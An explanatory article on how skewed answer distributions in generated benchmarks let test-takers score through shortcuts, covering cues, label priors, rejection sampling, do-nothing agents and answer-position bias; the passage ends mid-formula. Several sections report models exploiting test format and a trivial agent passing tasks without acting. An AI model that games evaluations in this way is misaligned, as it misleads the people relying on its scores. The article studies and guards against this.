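# Controlling answer distributions in generated evaluations so that shortcuts do not score

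## What is a shortcut, and how does the distribution of answers create one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Programs and language models now produce many benchmarks, and the correct answers in them often follow a pattern, such as one answer coming up too often or the correct option tending to be the longest. A system that picks up the pattern can score well without the ability the benchmark should measure.

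Suppose a true-or-false test has 200 statements, exactly half of them true. The writer took more care over the true statements, adding dates and qualifications, so 70 of the 100 true statements are long, compared with 30 of the 100 false ones.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Short | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The rule "long means true, short means false" correctly labels 70 true statements and 70 false ones, or 140 out of 200 (70%). Applying it requires no knowledge of the subject.

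Each statement, together with everything else the test-taker sees with it, is an *item*, and its correct answer is the *key*. In a multiple-choice item, the key is the correct option and the *distractors* are the wrong ones. The *chance level* is the expected score of uniform random guessing, which is 50% here and would be 25% with four options. Length is a *cue*, a feature of the item that predicts the key without requiring the intended skill. A *shortcut* is a strategy that scores above chance by using cues instead of that skill. A *blind score* is what a test-taker scores when the part of the item that should be necessary (the question, an image, a premise) is missing. For example, a test-taker who knew the pattern and could see only the lengths of the 200 statements would have a blind score of 70%.

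### What a cue is worth

For any cue there is a best possible score, and it is easy to calculate. Call the cue *f* and its possible values *v*. The best strategy looks at the value and gives whichever answer *y* is most frequent among the items with that value:

$$\text{best score from } f = \sum_v p(v)\,\max_y\, p(y \mid f = v)$$

Here p(v) is the share of items with the value v, and p(y | f = v) is the share of those items whose key is y. In the example, half of the items are long, and 70% of these are true; the other half are short, and 70% of these are false. The sum is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7, which is the highest score a strategy that uses only length can get.

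Without a cue, the formula reduces to the largest *label prior*, the share of items for which a given answer is correct. Using a cue cannot lower the best score below this figure, but it need not raise it. Suppose that half the statements were long, and that 90% of the long statements and 70% of the short ones were true. Length and truth would be correlated, but "true" would be the better answer for both lengths, so the best score would be 80% with or without using length.

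The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, an older benchmark, is a real example. It presents a claim and a reason, and the test-taker chooses which of two sentences links them. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that in 64% of the items only one of the two sentences contained the word "not", and that this sentence was correct 61% of the time. They call the 64% the *coverage* of the cue and the 61% its *productivity*. A test-taker who followed the cue where it applied and guessed on the remaining items would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. That is only seven points above chance, but "not" was just the strongest of many such words. When Niven and Kao trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the two candidate sentences without the claim and reason, its best run reached 71%, compared with 77% for its best run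 on complete items.

The cue in the formula can also be a combination of features, which can be informative even when each feature alone is not. If the true statements were exactly the long ones with a number and the short ones without, length and numbers might each predict nothing alone, but together they would reveal every answer. Considering more features, however, increases the risk of finding a rule that works only on the items used to build it. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, gives the example of a medical dataset that includes the patient's name. A rule based on the name classifies every known patient correctly and is useless for a new one. Even rules built from a single attribute can look better than they are. On a dataset of 57 examples, such a rule reached 84.2% when Holte chose and scored it on the same data, against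 an average of 71.5% on held-out examples. The formula gives the true worth of a cue only if its proportions hold beyond the items used to estimate them.

### Overall frequency, frequency given a cue, and order

The simplest pattern is that some answers are correct more often than others. VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, includes questions about how many objects of some kind are in a room. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the answers to these questions are "2", so a system that always answers "2" does well on them without using the video.

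A designer can fix this by making the answers equally frequent overall, but one answer can still be more frequent *given a cue*. Suppose the 200 statements were originally 300, of which 200 were true, and 140 of the true ones were long. "Always true" would have scored 67% and the length rule 70%. The designer then deletes 100 true statements at random, which lowers the score of "always true" to 50%. But the deletion removes long and short statements in proportion, so about 70 of the 100 remaining true statements are long, and the length rule still scores about 70%.

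The same thing happens in TruthfulQA, a widely used test about common misconceptions. Its newer version pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, so half of the 1,580 answers are correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to six surface features of the answers, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the word count. It classified 68.9% of the answers held back from the fitting correctly, without seeing the questions. The negation count mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. Namjoo and colleagues point out that the right reply to a question about a misconception is often a denial, so the cue comes partly from the subject itself and not only from careless writing.

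Patterns can also lie in the order of the keys from one item to the next, and trying to even out the key frequencies can create them. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, examined ten published SATs, the American college admission test, and inferred that its makers arranged the keys to look balanced within every section. Among five-option questions, the key was in the same position as the previous key 16% of the time, compared with 20% under random placement. The other four positions shared the remaining 84%, an average of 21% each, so avoiding a repeat gains about one percentage point over random guessing. A better strategy is to answer all the questions one can, count how often each position appears among those answers, and choose the rarest position for the rest. In a simulation, examinees who knew half of the answers guessed 27% of the remaining questions correctly this way,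 compared with about 21% by random guessing.

A language model usually receives each item in a separate prompt, so it cannot see a sequence of correct answers unless the prompt begins with solved examples. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports that every model tested scored lower when the answers to all five examples were at the same position, whether A, B, C or D. The models evidently took that position as a hint, which was misleading in that experiment.

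### Patterns in the data and knowledge of the world

A high blind score can have causes other than a pattern in the answers. Brown and colleagues, who study tests with images and video, treat anything that makes the visual input redundant as a shortcut, and they distinguish two kinds. A *statistical* shortcut comes from a regularity in the dataset. In CV-Bench, another vision test, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, and bookcases are the closer object in none of 42. A *knowledge-based* shortcut comes from what the model already knows. "How tall is the refrigerator?" hardly requires a picture, since most refrigerators are about the same height.

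Comparing models of different sizes can help show whether they answer from knowledge of the world or from quirks of a dataset. Larger language models know more about the world, but they should be no better at guessing a quirk they weren't trained on. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one model family. Blind scores rose with size on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images, which suggests the models used knowledge, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. The two sources can overlap, though. Dishwashers barely vary in size, so a model can know their height beforehand or learn it from a few dozen answers in the dataset. Evening out the answer frequencies would not by itself make a picture necessary.

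A model that sees only the options of a multiple-choice item may also work out the missing question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item with four options (a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine). A test-taker might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is an ordinary shortcut, or might guess that the question is about recycling and answer that. *BenchMarker* therefore asks models to reconstruct the question, and counts a correct answer given without the question as a shortcut only if the reconstruction does not match the original. This check reduced the share of TruthfulQA items suspected of having a shortcut from 83% to 6%.

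That is compatible with the 68.9% that six surface features achieve on the same benchmark, because the two studies measured different things. Balepur and colleagues investigated how strong models arrive at their blind answers, while Namjoo and colleagues measured how well a classifier could do using the wording of the answers. A correct reconstruction of the question also doesn't prove that the model relied on it, since the model could still have chosen its answer by the wording.

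### What a model exploits now and what it could learn to exploit

Some models exploit the format of a test without any training on the benchmark. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did significantly better when they could reason over the options than when they had to answer in free text. A *prompted probe*, which is a model that receives blind items with no training on the benchmark, measures this kind of exploitation.

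Training on similar data can greatly raise a model's blind score. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 questions that they had generated about other rooms using VSI-Bench's own templates. Its score with video rose from 36.7 to 57.1, and its blind score rose from 25.9 to 44.7. Without the blind scores, the 20-point improvement with video would have looked like better spatial perception, and one could hardly have predicted the blind improvement from a blind test of the original model. To find out what a model *could* learn, one needs a *fitted probe*, which is trained on part of the benchmark's blind input and scored on the rest.

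Such training need not involve cheating. *SKT* (2026) used one pipeline to generate 4,000 training tasks for AI agents and a separate test of 100 tasks called SkillEval. The test shares no tasks with the training set and draws its skills from a separate pool. This is a sensible precaution against memorised answers, but it would not help if the pipeline introduced a regularity, because the regularity would appear in both sets.

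Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave a general description of this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions varied, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. The researchers call learning such a rule *shortcut learning*, where the rule succeeds on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Their point about testing applies directly to generated benchmarks. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, a rule about position earns the same score as a rule about shape.

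Models do not necessarily use every cue available to them. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict the answer keys of 19 benchmarks from the words and word pairs in their items. The classifiers predicted the keys well in several benchmarks and hardly at all in others. Some language models did better on the items that the classifiers got right, as one would expect if the models used the same words, but there were exceptions in both directions. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive.

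### What "generated" covers

Benchmarks can be generated in several ways, and each introduces patterns differently. The simplest way is to have a program fill in templates, as was done for most of VSI-Bench. The wording is uniform, so the answers reflect whatever is common in the underlying material. If rooms often contain two of something, for example, "two" will often be the right answer to a counting question.

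Other programs create a problem at random and leave the answer to a solver, a program that computes it. The keys are then correct, but nobody has chosen their distribution. Suppose a program draws two whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the question is whether their sum exceeds 100. The answers are almost balanced, with 50.5% "yes". But if the first number is 90, the answer is "yes" for 90 of the 100 possible second numbers, and if it is 10, for only 10 of them. The formula gives a best score of exactly 75% from the first number alone.

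Language models write the third kind of material, either whole questions or only the wrong answers, and its cues tend to be stylistic. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), most of the models that wrote questions made the correct option the longest of four in over half of their questions of one type. In HaluEval, a test for false statements by AI systems, the false answers are on average far longer than the true ones.

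Checking that every key is correct will not expose any of this. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes Syn-Ledger, a test in which an AI system must find the right documents in a file collection and compute an answer from them. A program recomputes each answer from the records and confirms that both required documents are necessary. The designers then deliberately made features such as filename, folder depth and search rank predict which documents matter, without changing any question or answer. Software that selects documents for a model can learn to go by the filename even though all the keys are still correct.

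## How much does the frequency of each answer give away?

A test-taker who gives the same answer to every item can, without reading anything, score the share of items for which that answer is correct. If half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", this earns 50%, which is chance. Answer frequencies can still help a test-taker when the overall split is even, because the type of question is usually visible and the answers within each type may be far from balanced.

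Suppose a program generates 200 questions about photographs of rooms from two templates.

| Template | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a ... in the room?" | 80 | 20 |
| "Is the ... next to the door?" | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Always answering "yes" scores 50%, because the two templates' imbalances cancel out and make the totals look fair. Answering "yes" to the first template and "no" to the second scores 160 out of 200, or 80%, and requires reading only the first few words of each question.

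The same happens in real datasets. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that the answer was "yes" for 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". They concluded that a designer has to balance the answers to each question, not only the answers overall.

Overall frequencies can also hide an imbalance because different types of question have different answers. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions, of which 565 ask for a count. More than half of these have the answer "2", which makes it a very good guess for a counting question, but counting questions with that answer make up only 5 to 6% of the whole test. In CV-Bench, the imbalance involves individual objects, such as books, which are nearly always the closer object.

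### Learning the frequencies without seeing the test

A model can exploit a skewed answer distribution only if it has learned which answers are common. LLaVA-Video-7B apparently had not learned this before Brown and colleagues trained it, since it scored 25.9 on VSI-Bench without video, below the 34.0 from always giving the most frequent answer for each question type. Training on 10,000 generated questions then raised its score by 18.8 points without video and 20.4 points with video.

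None of the 10,000 questions came from the test. Brown and colleagues extracted object counts, positions and room sizes from the training portions of three collections of scanned rooms, then used them to fill in VSI-Bench's templates for seven types of question. The model could still learn the test's answer frequencies, because these depend on what the rooms contain and what the templates ask, and both were the same in training. Learning them doesn't take much data either. If 55% of counting answers are "2", a random sample of 100 counting questions will usually include between 45 and 65 with that answer, which is enough to show that "2" is the best guess.

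The blind score after training, 44.7, is also well above the 34.0 a model would get by always giving the most common answer for each question type, so the model probably learned finer patterns too. For instance, beds in VSI-Bench average 216 cm in length, with a standard deviation of only 17 cm. Since the scoring gives partial credit for close numerical answers, a model that knows this average does well on questions about bed length without seeing the beds.

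Better vision may have helped the model answer some questions that it could also have guessed, so the 1.6-point difference between the two gains may understate how much vision contributed.

### Where the problem first appeared

*VQA*, the dataset that made this problem well known, was not generated by a program. People wrote its 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. *VQA* (2015) reports how well several strategies did on them, including three that ignore the photograph:

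| Strategy | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7% | 70.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Most common answer for the question type | 37.5% | 71.0% | 35.8% | 9.4% |
| Neural network, question only | 50.4% | 78.4% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Neural network, question and photograph | 57.8% | 80.5% | 36.8% | 43.1% |

Seeing the photograph as well as the question raised the network's score by only about seven points. On number questions the gain was two points, and a single fixed answer per question type did about as well as the network did with or without the photograph, so the label prior accounted for nearly all of its performance on those questions.

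Goyal and colleagues, like earlier researchers, attribute part of the skew to people writing the questions while looking at the photograph. These writers asked whether there was a clock tower, for example, only when there was one. For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" every time scored 87%. As a remedy, Goyal's team found, for each question, a second, similar photograph with a different answer. A program can avoid the writers' bias because it can ask about absent objects as easily as present ones, but its designer must then decide how often each answer should occur.

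### CLEVR: rejecting questions during generation

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, made that decision while generating the questions. Their images are computer drawings of three to ten objects, each with a random shape, size, material and colour. The program makes a question as follows:

1. It picks one of 90 *question families*. A family is a template for a small program, such as "filter by colour, filter by shape, count", together with several ways of wording it.
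2. It searches for values to fill in, such as "red" and "cube", and skips combinations that make the question ambiguous or part of it redundant.
3. It runs the small program on the list of objects in the image, which gives the answer.
4. It keeps or discards the question so that the answers within each family come out about equally frequent.

The last step is *rejection sampling*. For example, if 80 of 100 candidate questions had the answer "yes", the generator could keep all 20 "no" questions and a random quarter of the "yes" questions, leaving 20 of each.

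This worked well for many questions. When Johnson and colleagues trained a network on the questions without the images, it scored close to 12.5% on questions about colour, which have eight possible answers, and close to 50% on questions about size, which have two. But it reached 60% on questions about whether an object exists, even though "yes" and "no" were equally common. They suspect that longer descriptions are more often answered "no", because fewer objects fit "large red cube" than "red cube".

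A calculation shows why rejection sampling leaves such a cue in place. In an image of six random objects, with three shapes and eight colours, there is at least one cube 91% of the time and at least one red cube 23% of the time. Take 1,000 candidate questions about each. Together they have 1,137 "yes" answers and 863 "no" answers, so the generator discards about a quarter of the "yes" questions at random:

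| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| "Are there any cubes?" | 692 | 88 |
| "Are there any red cubes?" | 171 | 775 |
| Total | 863 | 863 |

The totals are now equal, but answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second is still right 85% of the time, compared with 84% before the balancing. In general, if the generator keeps a share *a* of the candidates with each answer, then for any feature *f* of the question

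$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{yes} \mid f)}{p_{\text{after}}(\text{no} \mid f)} = \frac{a_{\text{yes}}}{a_{\text{no}}} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{before}}(\text{yes} \mid f)}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{no} \mid f)}$$

The odds of "yes" change by the same factor for every description, so a description that made "yes" ten times as likely as another did will go on doing so, in terms of odds. The generator could instead balance each description separately, which would remove this cue but keep only 626 of the 2,000 candidates. It would also have to know that the description matters. (The effect in CLEVR itself is much milder than in this example, as the 60% shows.)

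For counting questions, the generator only pushed the answers towards equal frequency, because few questions can have the answer "ten". The image must contain ten objects and the question must apply to all of them. Always giving the most common answer scored 35%, the network without images scored 42%, and the best system tested, which used the images, scored 52%.

### GQA: flattening the answers afterwards

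An even distribution of answers is harder to achieve with questions about real photographs, and arguably less desirable. For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated 22 million questions from detailed annotations of 113,000 photographs, then balanced the questions to make guessing less rewarding while keeping real-world tendencies, such as most tomatoes being red.

Each question first gets two labels. The *global* label is the type of answer, such as colour, and the *local* label adds the subject, such as apple colour. The program balances the groups that share a global label, then those that share a local label. Within each group, it sorts the answers from most to least frequent and works down the list. At each step, it treats the answers so far as the head and the rest as the tail, and deletes questions from the head until the ratio of head to tail is no higher than a chosen limit. If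 600 of 1,000 questions about apple colour had the answer "red" and the limit were 1, the first step would delete 200 of the "red" questions. The second step would treat "red" and the next colour together as the head. Limits on the ratio between neighbouring answers ensure that the most frequent answer stays the most frequent.

The balancing spread the answers more evenly, raising the entropy of their distribution by 72%. After further deletions to remove near-duplicates and adjust the mix of question types, 1.7 million questions remained.

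The method preserves the order of the answers by frequency, so guessing the common ones still earns some reward. Guessing the most common answer in each global group scored 28.9%, and doing the same in each local group scored 31.3%. A network that read the questions without the photographs scored 41.1%, compared with 54.1% for the best system tested and 89.3% for people. Questions about whether an object exists were again the weak point. On these, guessing the most common local answer scored 54.0% and the network without photographs scored 74.3%, so most of what the network exploited there was in the wording of the questions, not in the group frequencies that the method controls.

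Hudson and Manning consider an educated guess legitimate when there is no other information, and they object to tests that punish models for having learned what is typical. That is a reasonable view of how a model should behave, but it is less helpful to someone reading a score, who cannot tell how many points came from guesses.

Later datasets adapted the method. *AGQA* (2021), which covers questions about video, adds an explicit stopping rule that lets the most frequent 20% of answers account for at most 30% of the questions. With ten possible answers, the top two could each be correct 15% of the time instead of 10%. The designers chose the rule partly to avoid deleting more than 90% of the questions. *ReasonVQA* (2025) keeps only the ten most frequent answers in each group, then repeatedly deletes questions with the most common of these answers. This makes the distribution flatter, but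 because the rarer answers are gone, always guessing the most common answer in a group scores at least 10%.

Balancing at one level can always leave a pattern at the next. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a four-line example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but each pair of words has only one label. A model could memorise the four pairs without understanding negation, and would then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing from which to learn the task. The paper is about training data, but a test designer faces a similar limit, because a complete question and its image together should determine the answer.

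### When doing nothing is the most common answer

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can have a label prior even though there is no list of answers to choose from. An agent can always do nothing, and in some tests that is often correct.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent as a customer service worker for an airline or a shop, and grades it by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct database is unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent using GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

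Repeating the tasks does not expose this strategy. τ-bench also reports how often an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task, and the GPT-4o agent's score fell below 25% on the shop tasks over eight attempts. The agent that does nothing still scores 38% and 6% over any number of attempts, because it behaves identically each time.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers publish the scores of such trivial agents. A designer can also change what counts as success, for example by requiring the agent to tell the customer that the request is not allowed. An agent that said nothing would then fail, but one that refused every request would still pass the forbidden ones. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a near-identical one that it should decline, and gives credit only for getting both right. An agent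 that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

### Scores that allow for guessing

When the items themselves cannot be changed, a different score can make guessing visible. The simplest remedy is to print the *per-type majority baseline*, the score of giving each question type its most common answer, next to the model's score. *Balanced accuracy* is the accuracy on the "yes" items and the accuracy on the "no" items, averaged with equal weight, so a constant answer always gets 50%. A *chance-corrected score* subtracts a baseline and rescales the rest:

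$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A strategy no better than the baseline gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

Return to the 200 questions about rooms, and suppose that they also contain a cue. Of the 100 "yes" questions, 88 are about large objects, and of the 100 "no" questions, 88 are about small ones. Three strategies that never look at a photograph then score as follows:

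| Strategy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Corrected, baseline 50% | Corrected, per-type baseline 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 | −1.5 |
| One fixed answer per template | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Yes" if the object is large | 88% | 88% | 0.76 | 0.4 |

Balanced accuracy exposes the first strategy but not the second, because the answers are balanced overall. The per-type baseline exposes both. None of the scores exposes the third strategy, whose results look just like those of a model that examined the photographs and made a few mistakes. A correction can remove only the shortcuts its baseline uses, and this baseline does not use object size. Size could be added, but only after someone discovers that it matters, and the fitted probe of Brown and colleagues is designed to find such shortcuts.

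A corrected score below zero also needs careful interpretation. The GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks, which is about −0.05 after correcting for the 38% that an agent would get by doing nothing. But it may well have completed tasks that an idle agent could not, and failed some where it should have left the database alone.

GQA's existence questions show how much shortcut performance a correction can miss. With the local prior of 54.0% as the baseline, the best system tested has a corrected score of 0.60, and the network that was given no photographs still has 0.44.

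## Does shuffling remove the clues in answer positions?

In a multiple-choice test, the simplest label prior is the share of items whose correct answer is at each position, A, B, C or D. Shuffling the options evens out these shares, but a model may still favour one position, and any clues in the wording of the options remain.

Language models have two position biases that are easy to confuse. A model writing questions puts the correct option in some positions more often than in others, which any test-taker can exploit. A model answering questions also favors some positions, but this affects only its own score. Both biases can favor the same position. For example, if half of the correct answers are at B, a model that answers B whenever it is unsure will get about half of its guesses right.

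### Where language models put the correct answer

In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option questions, about 1,000 per model on school subjects and 480 per model on news articles. Five models that can process images wrote another 480 each about pictures. No model spread the correct answers evenly across the four positions, and models from the same family had similar biases. Llama models favoured A on school subjects and pictures, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to favour B, and Google's Gemini models favoured B and C. Nearly all the models made D the correct answer too rarely.

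The skew can be large. Gemini-3-Pro put the correct answer at A in 13.4% of its school questions, and the total deviation from an even split reported by Tang and colleagues implies that about 83% of correct answers were at B or C and about 4% at D. A test-taker who picked B or C at random would score over 40% on these questions without reading them. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) found that people writing a single question also prefer to put the answer in a middle position, by a ratio of up to 3 or 4 to 1, and that people who guess prefer to choose those positions.

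The letters do not seem to cause the skew. When Tang and colleagues had the models write options without letters, nine of the ten models put the correct option first more often. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share rose from 28.5% to 55.2%.

Tang's team added an instruction to keep the correct answers approximately balanced across A, B, C and D, which made the answer keys more even. On the questions about news articles, the skew almost disappeared for Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, but smaller models still struggled to balance their keys.

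Balancing the totals does not make the positions random, however. With the balancing instruction in place, Tang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations at the end of each question, before the models had written the options. The classifiers predicted the position of the key better than chance. The position may depend on the question, or on the keys already used in the same list. Without the instruction, it certainly varied with the subject, since most models favoured A in mathematics.

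Huynh, Dao and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-70B to generate the 3,190 questions in *VietMed-MCQ*, a benchmark on Vietnamese traditional medicine. The correct answer was B in 50.3% of them, A in 22.4%, C in 20.1% and D in 7.2%. Always answering B would therefore score 50.3%, while Vistral-7B, a model built for Vietnamese, scored 54.8% with the options shuffled. One medical expert and four students reviewed 500 of the questions and accepted 94.2% without changes, but reviewers who judge questions one at a time have no reason to notice a skewed answer key. Huynh and colleagues found the skew by counting the answers. They shuffle the options whenever they run the test, but the skew remains for anyone who uses the original order.

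### What a shuffle guarantees

Suppose that a model picks position *j* with frequency q_j and pays no attention to what the options say. After a uniform shuffle, each of the four positions holds the key with probability 1/4, so the model's expected score is

$$\sum_j q_j \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

whatever its preferences are. This also holds within every subject and every type of question, because the shuffle takes no account of the question. Deleting items until the totals match gives no such guarantee, as CLEVR's existence questions showed.

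The guarantee holds only on average over many shuffles. In one shuffled test of 200 items, the share of correct answers at A will usually be between 19% and 31%, so a model that always answers A could gain or lose a few points. With 3,000 items, the range narrows to about 23% to 27%.

Some options cannot move freely. "Both A and C" can become wrong if the options it refers to move, and "none of the above" makes sense only at the end. If a designer keeps "none of the above" last, the share of items for which it is correct becomes a label prior that shuffling cannot change.

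### Which positions models favour when they answer

In 2024, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that 20 models favored certain options. They attributed this mainly to the letters, because a model may assign extra probability to the token "A" whatever that letter stands for. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this explanation by showing models the options, but not the questions, from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters as labels, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so its tendency to avoid the first position hardly depends on the label. The share of the last option varied more, from 31.0% to 47.7%, so labels do have some influence.

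Position matters most when a model is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) recounts that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered options, and that they suspected models were wavering between their top two or three choices. The same paper gives an exact version of this idea. Suppose a model sees each question several times, with every option appearing equally often in every position. If it chooses the same option each time, it picks every letter equally often, so the question adds nothing to an overall preference. The overall gap between its most-picked and least-picked letters is therefore the share of questions on which the chosen option changes, multiplied by the gap among those questions. For example, if a model changes its choice on 10% of questions, and on these picks its favourite letter 60 percentage points more often than its least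 favourite, the overall gap is 6 points.

That would help explain why the problem has shrunk in stronger models, which are unsure less often. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer of every question in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to A, then to B, C and D, and compared the four scores. The table gives the gap between the best and the worst position, in percentage points:

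| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune" to position bias, but most of their evidence for strong models comes from English. On a Chinese version of the questions, the gap for GPT-5.2 was 20.8 points, even with step-by-step reasoning.

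Such a preference distorts the overall score much less when the keys are balanced across positions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) also reports results with each key moved through all four positions, and some models avoided D. The test's keys were already roughly balanced, and a single run in the original order gave almost the same score as the average of the four runs.

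### Separating a habit from a reading of the options

A blind score can mislead when correct answers are unevenly spread across positions. Ovcharov's exam bank has more correct answers at A than at any other position, so a model that nearly always answers A will score above 25% without using the options' content. Ovcharov distinguishes this habit from real use of the options by putting the correct answer in each position in turn.

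Let a_A be the model's blind accuracy when every key is at A, and define a_B, a_C and a_D in the same way. If the model's choice does not depend on what the options say, then moving the key does not change what it picks. It answers A with frequency q_A regardless, and is correct exactly that often when every key is at A, so a_A = q_A. The same is true of the other positions. Since the model always picks one of the four,

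$$\frac{a_A + a_B + a_C + a_D}{4} = \frac{q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

After the four options are shuffled, a model that favors certain positions scores 25% on average, however strong its preference. A score reliably above that must come from the content of the options, provided the question is hidden. Otherwise the higher score would also reflect the skill that the test is meant to measure.

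Llama 3.1 8B is a useful example, because it answered A on 92% of the items. Ovcharov did not run the forced placements with this model, but its choices show what to expect. If the choices ignored content, the four accuracies would be 92%, 0%, 7% and 1%, which average 25%. In the published order, the same habit earns more:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model picks it | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 100% |
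| Share of keys | 29.0% | 24.5% | 24.1% | 22.3% | 100% |
| Product | 26.7% | 0% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 28.6% |

Using unrounded figures, Ovcharov calculates that the habit alone would produce a score of 28.7%. The model's actual blind score was 29.2%, only half a percentage point higher. Without this comparison, that score would look like a modest ability to recognise correct answers.

Multiplying pick rates by key shares in this way needs only one run, but it treats the pick rates as pure habit. If a model can recognise some of the keys, its pick rates partly follow the keys, and the calculation credits a little of that recognition to habit. Forcing the positions avoids this, at the price of four runs. Ovcharov did it for three models on 400 items, all of which had survived a filter for guessable items:

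| Model | Gap between best and worst position | Sum of the four accuracies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% |

Nova Pro, a model from Amazon, has a clear preference for some positions, but its average accuracy is not statistically distinguishable from 25%. Sonnet has by far the strongest preference, but it also uses the content. It chose A in 7.7% of its answers and D in 45.0%, and its accuracy was higher than those shares, at 12.2% with the key at A and 65.0% with the key at D. GPT-5.6 has almost no preference and gets half of the items right without the question. Shuffling does not lower that score, because the correct option is recognisable in any position.

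### Shuffles, rotations and inverse placement

A single random shuffle needs no extra runs. Showing each item several times, with the options in different orders, can remove the remaining luck. With four *rotations* (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), every option appears once in every position, so a model that always gives the same letter scores exactly 25%. However, rotations mostly keep the same options next to each other. Using every possible order removes that pattern too, but it takes 24 runs per item for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten.

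Averaging the scores across shuffled runs estimates how well the model does on a randomly ordered item. Grading only the model's most frequent choice measures a different system, one that votes across runs and may well be more accurate than a typical single answer.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, propose placing the keys where the particular model is least likely to look. They first send it thousands of *null prompts*, which ask it to choose among meaningless strings of letters, and record how often it picks each position. If it picks position *i* with frequency p_i, they put the key there with a probability proportional to 1/p_i. (They also tend to put the distractor most similar to the key far away from it.) With *n* options, the chance of hitting the key through position alone is then

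$$\sum_i p_i \cdot \frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j} = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j} \le \frac{1}{n}$$

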